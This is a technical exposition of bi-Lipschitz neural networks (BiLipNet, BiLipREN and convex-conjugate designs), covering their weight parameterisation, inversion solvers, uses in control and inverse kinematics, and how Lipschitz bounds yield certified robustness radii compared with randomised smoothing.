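Without H, if G has rows (3, 1) and (1.5, −2), then Z has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and the transform returns the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees. With H, if G is any single number and H = −0.5, then Z = 0.25, and the transform returns the column vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

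The transform uses a matrix inverse, which a computer can calculate directly up to rounding, so it avoids the underestimates of power iteration.

### From free parameters to weights

Wang and colleagues call the layer in Theorem 3.2 a feed-through layer. Written out one hidden layer at a time, it computes

zₖ = σ(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + Uₖx + bₖ),  y = μx + Y₁z₁ + … + Y_L z_L + b_y.

The paths through a single hidden layer keep gradients from vanishing, while the longer paths let the layer represent more complicated functions. Extending a 2023 construction by Wang and Manchester for networks with only an upper bound, Wang and colleagues compute the weights as follows:

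1. For each hidden layer k, apply the Cayley transform to two free matrices. The transposes of the resulting blocks are Aₖ and Bₖ, which satisfy AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ = I. The first hidden layer has no predecessor, so it has only A₁.
2. Apply the transform to another pair of free matrices, discard the top block and call the bottom block Q. It has one row per hidden neuron and one column per input, and it never lengthens a vector. Let Qₖ be the rows for hidden layer k.
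3. Let Ψₖ be the diagonal matrix with entries eᵈ, one free number d per neuron.
4. Compute Vₖ = 2BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀ and Sₖ = AₖQₖ − BₖQₖ₋₁, leaving out the terms with B for the first hidden layer.
5. Set Uₖ = √(2γ) Ψₖ⁻¹Sₖ, Wₖ = Ψₖ⁻¹VₖΨₖ₋₁, Yₖ = √(γ/2) SₖᵀΨₖ and Λₖ = Ψₖ²/2.

The formulas above satisfy the theorem's first condition, Y = UᵀΛ, as substitution shows. The paper's appendix repeats the formula for Y with Ψ⁻¹ in place of Ψ, which would violate that condition.

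To check the second condition, let R be the matrix with the blocks Aₖ on its diagonal and −Bₖ just below it. Stacking the Sₖ gives S = RQ, and substitution gives

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ = ΨRRᵀΨ  and  (2/γ)YᵀY = ΨRQQᵀRᵀΨ.

The second matrix differs from the first only by the factor QQᵀ in the middle. QQᵀ has no eigenvalue above 1, so the first matrix minus the second has no negative eigenvalue, as the theorem requires. Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, that every layer satisfying the theorem's condition comes from some choice of the free parameters, so training with these parameters excludes no layer that the theorem can certify.

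The formulas reproduce the two-hidden-layer example from the discussion of Theorem 3.2, y = x + z₁ + z₂ with z₁ = max(0, x) and z₂ = max(0, x + z₁), which had certified bounds (1, 5). Setting d = 0.347 for both neurons, H = −0.268 for the second hidden layer, and H = (−0.5, −0.866) for Q gives A₂ = 0.866, B₂ = 0.5, Q = (0.5, 0.866) and S = (0.5, 0.5), so every weight is 1.

Suppose a training step changes −0.268 to −0.5. Then A₂ = 0.6 and B₂ = 0.8, and the weight between the hidden neurons rises from 1 to 1.6. The formulas also reduce the second neuron's input and output weights from 1 to 0.24, and the bounds (1, 5) still hold. Raising the weight between the neurons to 1.6 without reducing the others would have violated the condition.

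Wang and colleagues found that training improved when they forced QᵀQ = I. Under their published formulas, setting the square free matrix for Q to zero does not enforce this condition, although they write that it does. With one input, for example, that matrix has no effect, and Q has length 1 only if its other free parameters do. When a layer has at least as many hidden neurons as inputs, applying the Cayley transform directly to a matrix the size of Q does enforce the condition.

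### Orthogonal layers

The full BiLipNet alternates these strongly monotone layers with orthogonal layers, which compute Px + q for an orthogonal matrix P and a bias q. The orthogonal layers have distortion 1, so they can rotate the data between monotone layers without weakening the certificate. Zhang and colleagues compare the design to the singular value decomposition, which factors any invertible matrix into an orthogonal matrix, a positive diagonal matrix, which is strongly monotone, and another orthogonal matrix.

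The Cayley transform can also produce P, but when P is square, it gives only matrices with determinant 1, so it cannot produce a reflection. Zhang and colleagues obtain the matrices with determinant −1 by multiplying the transform's output by a Householder reflection, which mirrors space in a learned plane.

The bounds hold for any biases, so an unconstrained network can, for example, compute BiLipNet's biases from a second input p. The resulting network is still (μ, ν)-Lipschitz in x for every fixed p, but the certificate does not limit how the output changes with p.

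### Running BiLipNet backwards

The inverse undoes the layers in reverse order. An orthogonal layer takes one multiplication, x = Pᵀ(y − q). A monotone layer requires solving an equation. Let ẑ = Ψz be the rescaled hidden values, and let V be the matrix with the blocks Vₖ just below its diagonal. Solving the output equation for x gives

x = (y − b_y − √(γ/2) Sᵀẑ)/μ,

and substituting this into the hidden layers gives

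ẑ = σ̂((V − (γ/μ)SSᵀ)ẑ + b_z),

where σ̂ is the rescaled activation and b_z depends only on y and the biases. Unlike the forward pass, this equation needs an iterative solver, because SSᵀ generally connects every hidden neuron to every other. It has exactly one solution.

Wang and colleagues find it with a method that Davis and Yin published in 2017 for sums of three monotone operators. An activation with slopes in [0, 1] is the proximal operator of some convex function f, meaning that σ̂(v) is the z that minimises ½‖v − z‖² + f(z). For ReLU, f is zero for nonnegative z and infinite otherwise. This turns the equation for ẑ into

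0 ∈ [(I − V)ẑ − b_z] + ∂f(ẑ) + (γ/μ)SSᵀẑ,

where ∂f is the set of slopes of f. The sign ∈ appears because f can have several slopes at a kink. Each of the three terms is easy to handle separately. With step size α, one round of the algorithm updates a vector u as follows:

1. Compute z = argmin ½‖u − z‖² + αf(z). For ReLU, this is max(0, u).
2. Solve ((1 + α)I − αV)z⁺ = 2z − u − α(γ/μ)SSᵀz + αb_z for z⁺, one hidden layer at a time.
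3. Replace u by u + z⁺ − z.

The algorithm converges for any step size α between 0 and 1/(τ − 1). The third term sets the upper limit. By construction, SSᵀ has no eigenvalue above 2, so the third term has a Lipschitz bound of 2γ/μ. The Davis–Yin theorem allows steps up to twice the reciprocal of that bound, which is μ/γ, or 1/(τ − 1). The limit is 0.25 at τ = 5 and about 0.02 at τ = 50.

The one-neuron layer y = 0.5x + 3.5 max(0, x) from earlier sections has a distortion of 8. Starting from u = 0 with ψ = 1 and α = 0.1, the iteration for recovering x from y = 4 gives successive estimates of 2.91, 1.52, 1.14, 1.04 and 1.01, which approach the correct value of 1.

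### The solver comparison

Wang and colleagues tested the solver on the network they had trained to imitate the 20-dimensional Rosenbrock function. It has the form f(x) = ½‖G(x)‖² + c, where G is a BiLipNet, and they call this form a PLNet. Its only minimum is the point where G(x) = 0, so inverting G at zero finds it. The inverse-Lipschitz bound also ensures that f has no other flat points. The gradient of f is JᵀG(x), where J is the Jacobian of G, and its length is at least μ‖G(x)‖. This gives the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition that the network is named after:

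½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ²(f(x) − min f).

Davis–Yin splitting converged much faster than two alternatives at both τ = 5 and τ = 50. One was Adam, a standard gradient method, applied directly to f with the best of five learning rates. The other was the forward step method, which inverts each monotone layer F by repeating x ← x − α(F(x) − y). Davis–Yin needed fewer rounds at τ = 5 than at τ = 50. At the minimum it found for τ = 5, the true function had a value of 0.041, compared with 0.475 at the best of the 10,000 training points.

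The forward step method could have converged faster with a larger step. The experiment used μ/ν², the standard step for a map known only to be μ-strongly monotone and ν-Lipschitz. But every layer that Theorem 3.2 certifies is an i-ResNet layer apart from a scale factor, so the i-ResNet's own iteration applies. That iteration corresponds to a step of α = 2/(μ + ν) and multiplies the error by at most (τ − 1)/(τ + 1) each time. At τ = 5, this guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error within 12 steps, compared with 226 for the smaller step. At τ = 50, the figures are 116 and about 23,000. Because the experiment did not test the larger step, it does not show how much splitting improves on simple iteration.

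### Bounds from a convex function

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi build both bounds into the whole network instead of multiplying bounds for each layer. They use the fact that the gradient of a suitable convex function is bi-Lipschitz. A function is μ-strongly convex if it remains convex after subtracting (μ/2)‖x‖², and its gradient is then μ-strongly monotone. If the gradient is also ν-Lipschitz, it satisfies both bounds.

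Their construction starts with an input-convex network, whose output is a convex function of its input because the weights between its hidden layers are nonnegative and its activations are convex and nondecreasing. Adding ‖v‖²/(2γ) to the output, where v is this network's input, gives a function E(v) that is (1/γ)-strongly convex. They then take its Legendre–Fenchel transform,

E*(x) = max over v of ⟨v, x⟩ − E(v).

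This operation exchanges strong convexity for smoothness, so the gradient of E* has a Lipschitz bound of γ. It is also monotone, because E* is convex. The gradient equals the maximising vector v*(x), and the final network outputs

F(x) = μx + v*(x),

which is (μ, μ + γ)-Lipschitz. As in BiLipNet, the output is μx plus a monotone part with Lipschitz bound γ, but here the convex network can be arbitrarily deep without loosening the bounds. For example, E(v) = v²/7 + 10 max(0, −v) gives v*(x) = 3.5 max(0, x) for all x above −10. With μ = 0.5, this is the one-neuron layer again.

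To test how tight the bounds were, they fitted the line y = 50x with networks limited to a Lipschitz bound L. Their network fitted it exactly from L = 50, the smallest bound that allows a slope of 50. The spectrally normalised network needed L to be about 100.

The forward pass is slower because it has to solve an optimisation problem to find v*(x) for every input. The problem is strongly convex, so gradient descent converges to the solution, but a program has to stop after finitely many steps. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi prove that, for two inputs at least δ apart, stopping early can weaken either bound by at most the sum of the two solution errors divided by δ. This result doesn't cover inputs that are arbitrarily close together. If E is smooth and the step sizes follow a set schedule, they also prove an upper bound that holds after any number of steps. They don't prove an equivalent lower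 bound, although the lower bound behaved similarly in their experiments. A certificate for μ therefore applies to the exact solution and only approximately to the program's output.

Inverting the network also takes one convex optimisation. For a given output w, v minimises ½‖v − w‖² + μE(v) by convex duality, and the input is x = (w − v)/μ. In the example above, w = 4 gives v = 3.5 and x = 1.

### Implicit layers

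Other designs define a layer by an equation between input and output. Wang and colleagues cite the implicit normalizing flows of Lu and colleagues (2021) and the monotone-operator flows of Ahn and colleagues (2022), and note that both need an iterative solver in each direction. An implicit layer can, for example, define y by

x + g₁(x) = y + g₂(y),

where g₁ and g₂ have a Lipschitz bound c below 1. The left side changes by at least (1 − c)‖Δx‖ and at most (1 + c)‖Δx‖, and the right side obeys the same limits in terms of Δy. The layer therefore has the bounds μ = (1 − c)/(1 + c) and ν = (1 + c)/(1 − c), which are 1/3 and 3 at c = 0.5. An i-ResNet layer with the same c has bounds of 0.5 and 1.5, so its slope can never reach 2.

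A monotone-operator layer can define y by x − y = g(x + y), where g again has a Lipschitz bound c. The triangle inequality gives the same two bounds, and the layer is also monotone. Swapping x and y only changes the sign of g, so the inverse has the same form. In both designs, a tighter bound on g gives a tighter certificate.

| Construction | Certified bounds | Forward pass | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
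| i-ResNet layer | 1 − c and 1 + c | Direct | Fixed-point iteration |
| BiLipNet monotone layer | Chosen μ and ν | Direct | Davis–Yin splitting |
| Kinoshita and Toyoizumi | Chosen μ and ν, for the whole network | Convex optimisation | Convex optimisation |
| Implicit or monotone-operator layer, as above | (1 − c)/(1 + c) and (1 + c)/(1 − c) | Fixed-point iteration | Fixed-point iteration |

### BiLipREN: networks with memory

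In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues extended BiLipNet to dynamical systems, which turn one signal into another and keep an internal state. At each time t, such a system computes

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ),  yₜ = h(sₜ, xₜ),

where s is the state, x the input and y the output. If h is invertible in x, one can recover the input signal from the output signal step by step. But the person running the inverse may not know the system's initial state, and an error in it could grow over time. Bi-Lipschitz bounds between signals that start from the same state do not rule this out.

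Zhang and colleagues therefore also require the system and its inverse to be contracting. Two runs of a contracting system with the same input but different initial states approach each other exponentially, so their difference at time t is at most κρᵗ times the initial difference, with ρ below 1. The square root of the summed squared differences over all times is then at most κ/√(1 − ρ²) times the initial difference. For a model in the 2025 paper with κ = 3.03 and ρ = 0.9, this factor is about 7, however long the signal runs. In the July 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues bound the error of a reconstructed input by a constant times the initial state error plus 1/μ times the size of the output disturbance.

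One inequality certifies all of this. For two runs, let V be a measure of the distance between their states, and require

Vₜ₊₁ ≤ ρ²Vₜ + 2⟨Δyₜ, Δxₜ⟩ − (2μν/(μ + ν))‖Δxₜ‖² − (2/(μ + ν))‖Δyₜ‖².

If both runs have the same input, then Δx = 0 and V shrinks at every step, so the effect of the system's initial state fades. The same holds for the inverse if both runs have the same output, since then Δy = 0. Without any state, the inequality reduces to the ball condition that every layer certified by Theorem 3.2 satisfies.

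The BiLipREN implements this with recurrent equilibrium networks, which connect a linear dynamical system to a layer of activations. A direct parameterisation ensures that the weights always satisfy the condition, and orthogonal layers again sit between the certified ones. Both papers print the resulting matrix inequality with its two constants swapped. For a system that only multiplies its input by a number d, the printed version requires d to lie between 1/ν and 1/μ instead of between μ and ν.

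Only one direction can avoid an iterative solver, as in BiLipNet, but the user can choose which. For a generative model of vehicle paths, Zhang and colleagues made the map from data to noise explicit because training uses that direction, so generating new paths requires the solver.

They also tested the model on four carts connected by nonlinear springs. It had to predict the last cart's position from the force on the first, and its inverse had to recover the force from the position. The table gives errors for ν = 8, relative to the size of the true signal. In the attacked columns, an adversary could change the signal by up to 0.05 at each time step.

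| μ | Prediction | Prediction, attacked | Recovered input | Recovered input, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.179 | 0.287 | 0.381 | 0.610 |
| 0.05 | 0.198 | 0.308 | 0.404 | 0.463 |
| 0.1 | 0.216 | 0.321 | 0.415 | 0.452 |
| 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.390 | 0.399 | 0.411 |

A contracting network without a guaranteed inverse predicted better, with an error of 0.152. Under attack, however, its error was 0.373, worse than BiLipREN's at every μ in the table except 0.5. Lowering μ improves prediction but makes the inverse more sensitive to disturbances, consistent with the factor 1/μ. Even without an attack, the recovered input was off by about 40% of its size. The certificate limits how much disturbances can add to this error, but it does not make the learned model accurate.

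A pure time delay has no inverse that works in real time, because the inverse would need future outputs. Zhang and colleagues handle delays with dynamic orthogonal layers, which preserve the distance between signals and are stable when run backwards over recorded data. They trained a BiLipREN followed by such a layer on a system with a three-step delay. The orthogonal layer learned approximately the delay, and the BiLipREN learned the remaining, invertible part of the system.

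Zhang and colleagues also used this combination to control the water levels in a simulated four-tank system. The controller chooses pump settings by running the learned inverse. Its tracking error was 0.070 at μ = 0.01, 0.045 at μ = 0.5 and 0.060 at μ = 1. A very small μ made the controller amplify sensor noise, while a large μ kept the model from fitting the tanks well. A theorem in the paper guarantees stability if the mismatch between the model and the tanks has a small enough Lipschitz constant relative to μ. But they only estimated that constant from sampled signals, so the experiment does not certify stability.

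### BiLipNet for inverse kinematics

Inverse kinematics is the problem of finding joint angles that put a robot's hand or feet in a desired position. A robot with more joints than the task requires usually has infinitely many solutions, some better than others. *LOInK* (Somerfield, Abood and colleagues, 2026) trains a BiLipNet to find good solutions directly.

The network maps a robot's joint settings x to two groups of outputs. Training fits the first group to the position y that the robot reaches. It also fits a quadratic function of the second group, z, to a quantity to be minimized, such as the force on the robot's feet. This function is smallest at z = 0. To find settings that reach a new position y and keep this quantity low, the program inverts the network at (y, 0). The training data do not need to contain any optimal solutions.

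The inverse-Lipschitz bound limits how fast the joints have to move. If the desired position changes smoothly, the joint settings change at most 1/μ times as fast. Somerfield and colleagues set μ = 0.1 for their first two robots, which allows the joint settings to change up to 10 times as fast as the desired position. They learned ν during training, with a small penalty on distortion. On a simple three-joint arm, a larger μ gave visibly smoother motion.

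Their hardest test was a model of Magneto, a four-legged climbing robot with 16 joints and magnetic feet. The network had to place the feet while spreading the load between them, and its biases depended on the direction of gravity relative to the body. The network took 5.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 171 for IPOPT, a standard optimisation program. IPOPT placed the feet more accurately and reached a slightly lower average objective value, 0.227 against 0.237. The bound on joint speed applies only while the direction of gravity is fixed, because the network that computes the biases from that direction has no certified bounds.

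On a simulated soft robot arm, the BiLipNet's average position error was 0.44 millimetres, against 1.42 for IKFlow, a normalizing flow that generates many possible solutions without ranking them by cost. The BiLipNet's average cost was less than half of IKFlow's, but its largest position error was 35 millimetres, on an arm 300 millimetres long. The bounds guarantee that the inverse exists and changes smoothly, but a solution's accuracy depends on how well the network fits the robot. Somerfield and colleagues say that a solution may need refining afterwards. They also note that a single invertible map assumes the solutions for each position form one connected set, which is not true of every robot.

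## How does a bound become a guarantee about a prediction?

The constructions so far limit how far a network's outputs can move, but the user of a classifier wants to know whether the predicted class can change. That depends on ν and on how far the network's features are from a point where the classifier would predict another class.

### The certified radius

Suppose a network G with Lipschitz bound ν turns an input x into features G(x), and a linear head turns the features into one score per class:

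sᵢ(x) = ⟨wᵢ, G(x)⟩ + bᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the row of the head's weight matrix for class i, and bᵢ is a bias. Let a be the predicted class, the one with the highest score, and let mᵢ = sₐ(x) − sᵢ(x) be its margin over another class i.

A perturbation δ changes this margin by ⟨wₐ − wᵢ, G(x + δ) − G(x)⟩, since the biases cancel. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the Lipschitz bound, the change is at most ‖wₐ − wᵢ‖ν‖δ‖. Class a therefore stays ahead of class i as long as ‖δ‖ is below mᵢ/(ν‖wₐ − wᵢ‖). The prediction cannot change until some rival catches up, so the certified radius is

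r = min over i ≠ a of mᵢ/(ν‖wₐ − wᵢ‖).

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) proved this for ν = 1 in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, and the general case follows by rescaling. The formula does not involve μ, so an upper bound is enough to certify a network's predictions.

For example, let ν = 2, and suppose the runner-up is 1.2 behind and its row differs from the winner's by a vector of length √2. The certified radius is then 1.2/(2√2), or about 0.42. A third class that is 1.5 behind, with a row difference of length 2, would reduce the radius to 0.375, so the runner-up does not always determine the radius.

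An older formula treats the head as part of the network. If the whole score function has a Lipschitz bound L, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 L‖δ‖, so the radius is the smallest margin divided by √2 L. When L is calculated as ν times the head's spectral norm, this radius is never larger than the one above and can be much smaller. With two classes whose rows have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, the row difference has length 1, but √2 times the spectral norm is 1.73, so the older formula gives a radius 42% smaller for the same network.

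Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen ε. This is a lower bound on the share that is actually robust. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed on more inputs.

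### An upper limit from μ

When G also has an inverse-Lipschitz bound μ and maps its input space onto the whole feature space, we can bound the gap between the certified robustness and the true robustness. The argument below is derived from the definitions, not taken from a published theorem.

Because the head is linear, the points in feature space where classes a and i have equal scores form a flat boundary. The distance from G(x) to that boundary is mᵢ/‖wₐ − wᵢ‖. Let d be the smallest of these distances over all other classes i. Class a has the highest score at every point within distance d of G(x), and another class has the highest score just beyond the nearest boundary point z.

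- Any input x′ with a different prediction has features at least d away from G(x). Since G stretches distances by at most ν, x′ is at least d/ν away from x. This is the certified radius again.
- Since G is a bijection, some input has z as its features. Since G⁻¹ stretches distances by at most 1/μ, this input is at most d/μ away from x. It is a tie, and inputs arbitrarily close to it have a different prediction.

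The distance from x to the nearest input with a different prediction is therefore between d/ν and d/μ, so the certificate understates this distance by at most a factor of τ. In the example above, d = 1.2/√2 = 0.85. If μ = 0.5, the nearest change of prediction is between 0.42 and 1.70 away. A perturbation of length 0.3 cannot change the prediction, and some perturbation of length just over 1.70 does. The two bounds don't determine whether a perturbation of length 1 can change it.

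μ and ν alone cannot give tighter limits. For the linear map G(x₁, x₂) = (2x₁, 0.5x₂), if the decision boundary is 0.85 away in feature space and perpendicular to the first axis, the input has to move 0.42 to reach it. If the boundary is perpendicular to the second axis, the input has to move 1.70. The certificate is four times too small in the second case because it is calculated as if the network stretched most in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of each score difference directly, for instance with LipSDP, can remove this looseness, but it requires solving a separate problem for each pair of classes.

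Because the network is invertible, a program can also construct the adversarial point by computing z from the head's weights and running the network backwards to find the matching input. The distance from the original input to this point is an upper limit on how far away that input's nearest change of prediction is. Apart from solver and rounding errors, this distance is never more than d/μ. The constructed point need not be the closest one. If the boundary in the linear example lies at 45 degrees to the axes, inverting z gives a point 1.24 away, but the nearest change of prediction is 0.58 away.

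The argument fails for a network that has a μ but whose outputs do not cover the whole feature space. For example, G(x) = (x, 0) preserves all distances, so μ = ν = 1, but its second feature never changes. If the head depends only on that feature, no perturbation can change the prediction, however small d is. Even when G is a bijection of the whole space, the guaranteed point may have pixel values outside the valid range, so an attacker who must supply a valid image might be unable to use it. The argument also does not show that the true class is unchanged at that distance.

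### What the bracket says at high distortion

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so two images can be at most √3072, or about 55, apart. An upper limit above 55 therefore adds no information about valid images. The table applies d = 0.85 to the certified bounds of the image models from the earlier comparison of SNGP and BiLipNet.

| Certified part of the network | τ | Certified radius | Upper limit |
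|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4 | 0.42 | 1.70 |
| One component, c = 0.35 | 18.6 | 0.26 | 4.8 |
| Three components, c = 0.35 | about 6,400 | 0.023 | 149 |
| One component, c = 0.95 | 2.3 million | 0.059 | about 136,000 |

The bracket is informative only when the distortion of the full stack is small. At a distortion in the millions, it adds almost nothing to the certified radius. Even the three-component model at c = 0.35, which has the tightest bounds Wang and colleagues used for images, has an upper limit too large to be useful at this d.

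The factor τ is a worst case over all directions, but the certificate is exact if the score difference changes at the maximum rate along the shortest path to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe signed-distance classifiers, which are designed to have this property in two-class problems. Their single score has a gradient of length 1, so near the boundary its absolute value equals the distance to the boundary. The certificate then matches the smallest adversarial perturbation, and the network does not need an inverse-Lipschitz bound.

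For most networks with only an upper bound, the gap between certified and actual robustness is unknown. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the CPL network, a residual design with a proven Lipschitz bound of 1. Under a standard attack of size 0.8 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher than that of SOC, a design with orthogonal convolutions. The paper suggests that CPL's certified accuracy may suffer because the network's effective Lipschitz constant is below the proven bound. Its certificates would then understate its actual robustness.

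### Why a small ν needs large margins

Dividing a network's scores by 100 divides both its Lipschitz bound and its margins by 100, so the certified radius stays the same. A small bound gives a large certified radius only if the margins are large relative to it.

A prediction with a smaller margin can be safe over a larger distance if the network has a small Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around a CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56 and for a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1. The ResNet's margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times that distance. Because its margin can fall by at most √2 per unit of distance, this radius corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

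Ordinary training is not designed to produce large margins. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for two classes with margin m. Its slope is −0.27 at a margin of 1 and −0.007 at a margin of 5, so training soon does little to increase the margin of an image that the network already classifies well. Singla and colleagues say this is why 1-Lipschitz networks may end up with smaller margins than they could have.

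The simplest remedy is a hinge loss. For a network with Lipschitz bound L, it equals √2 Lε minus the margin, or zero if the margin is larger than √2 Lε. An image therefore contributes to the loss until the network certifies it at radius ε.

A smoother version subtracts an offset of √2 Lε from the true class's score before computing cross-entropy, and divides the scores by a temperature t. For two classes and offset k, this gives the loss

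t log(1 + e^((k − m)/t)).

At ε = 36/255 and L = 1, the offset is about 0.2. For an image with a margin of 0.5, the slope of the loss is −0.43 at temperature t = 1 but only −0.002 at t = 0.05. So at a low temperature the loss behaves like the hinge and barely increases this image's margin, while at a high temperature it keeps enlarging the margin. This is consistent with Brau and colleagues' finding that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii and reduce accuracy on clean images.

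Some losses build the certificate into the classification. GloRo adds an extra class, meaning "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 Lε. If the top two scores are 1.0 and 0.7 and L = 1, the extra class scores 0.9 at ε = 36/255, so the original class still has the highest score and the prediction is certified. At ε = 72/255 the extra class scores 1.1, so the prediction is not certified. Training with cross-entropy on all the classes rewards correct predictions that are also certified. EMMA, a later loss, adapts the offset to the rival class that is close. The logit-annealing loss reduces the reward for enlarging margins that already exceed the target.

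These losses differ mainly in which images they give larger certified radii, because a larger radius for one image can limit the radius of another. If two images are 1 apart and the network puts them in different classes, their certified radii add up to at most 1.

Singla and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the certified radius from the loss, but only for correctly classified images. Without that restriction, the term penalised misclassified images so heavily that the certificates for correctly classified images stayed small. The restricted term and a new activation function together raised the certified accuracy of a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 by 5.81 percentage points and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.29 points.

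Singla and colleagues also changed the head, fixing the length of each row at 1 and letting its direction vary. Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks required the rows to be orthogonal, so turning one class's row meant turning the others as well, which is especially awkward with 100 classes. Leaving the head unconstrained led to large rows and smaller certificates. Scaling up every row raises the margins and lowers the cross-entropy on correctly classified images, but it does not move the boundary, so training can improve the loss without improving the radius. On CIFAR-100, fixing only the row lengths raised the same network's clean accuracy by 4.80 points and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 4.71 points.

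Training can also adjust the margins and the Lipschitz bound together, without fixing the bound in advance. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) does this with a loss designed to enlarge the certified radius. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, it reports certified accuracy 7.5% above the previous best with the same clean accuracy.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

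The networks with the best published certificates have an upper bound only. Most of them give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, often with orthogonal weight matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare their own network with earlier designs. These are the figures for CIFAR-10, in percent, without extra training data:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
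|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

The radii are Euclidean distances between images with pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 36/255 could change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, it would change each by about two thirds of a step.

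At similar size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is higher than BRONet's by 0.6 points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest. AOL is still the best at 108/255, although its clean accuracy is 13 points below that of the large LipNeXt. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attributed this reduction to overfitting on a small dataset, and added training images generated by a diffusion model. A version with 512 million parameters then reached 92.7% clean accuracy, and 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% certified accuracy at the three radii.

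On CIFAR-100, the same enlarged setup reached 63.6% clean accuracy and 55.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. On ImageNet, which is harder, the largest LipNeXt (two billion parameters) reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy at the same radius. A separate model trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million parameters. Hu and colleagues report a 3-point lead in certified accuracy at 36/255, which holds against BRONet trained without generated images. BRONet trained with generated images has 86 million parameters and reached 40.7%, half a point behind LipNeXt.

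LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by updating them within the set of orthogonal matrices at each training step. It replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels. These operations preserve distances, so on their own they would allow an inverse-Lipschitz bound of μ = 1. The full network has no positive μ, because its activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which gives 1 and −1 the same output, and its final pooling keeps only the overall strength of each channel.

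Nobody seems to have published a certified robust accuracy for a network with both bounds. Wang and colleagues give none for BiLipNet. Their results on corrupted images guarantee nothing about the worst perturbation. The formula for a linear head does not apply directly to their image models, because those models end in a Gaussian process.

With a linear head instead, the calculation would take one forward pass per image. At c = 0.35, the three components of a BiLipNet have a combined ν of about 37. If the head's rows differ by √2, certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 7.3, before counting the layers between the components. Nobody appears to have reported whether a BiLipNet trained with a margin loss achieves such a margin.

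### Randomised smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two families of methods, Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing, as the state of the art for Euclidean perturbations. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If that class has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

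The formula holds for any base classifier, even one with no useful Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues explain that averaging over the noise creates a Lipschitz bound, since it makes Φ⁻¹ of each class probability change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the base classifier alone. A program must estimate p from samples, so it may certify an input wrongly. Hu and colleagues say that existing methods typically keep the rate of such errors below 0.1%, but that this is still too high for security-critical uses.

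Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that randomized smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes per input, whereas a Lipschitz network needs one. Even if every noisy copy gets the same class, 10,000 passes at an error rate of 0.1% certify a radius of at most 3.2σ, and 100,000 passes raise that limit only to 3.8σ. Lin and colleagues replace the noisy passes with an analytic approximation that treats the network as linear near the input, and they argue that the guarantee still holds.

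The base classifier must also be accurate on noisy images, or the vote will be too close to certify much robustness. One can train it on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses diffusion models as denoisers, so it can start from existing components. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that errors in the denoiser's noise estimate make images differ from the classifier's training data. They trained the classifier on the errors most likely to cause misclassification and report new best certified accuracies on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

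### Guarantees for sets of labels

A Lipschitz bound can also support a guarantee about the true label. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. It scores how badly each possible label fits the input and uses held-out examples to choose a threshold q. The set contains every label that scores at most q. If new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, averaged over inputs. An adversarial perturbation can break this guarantee by raising the true label's score above q.

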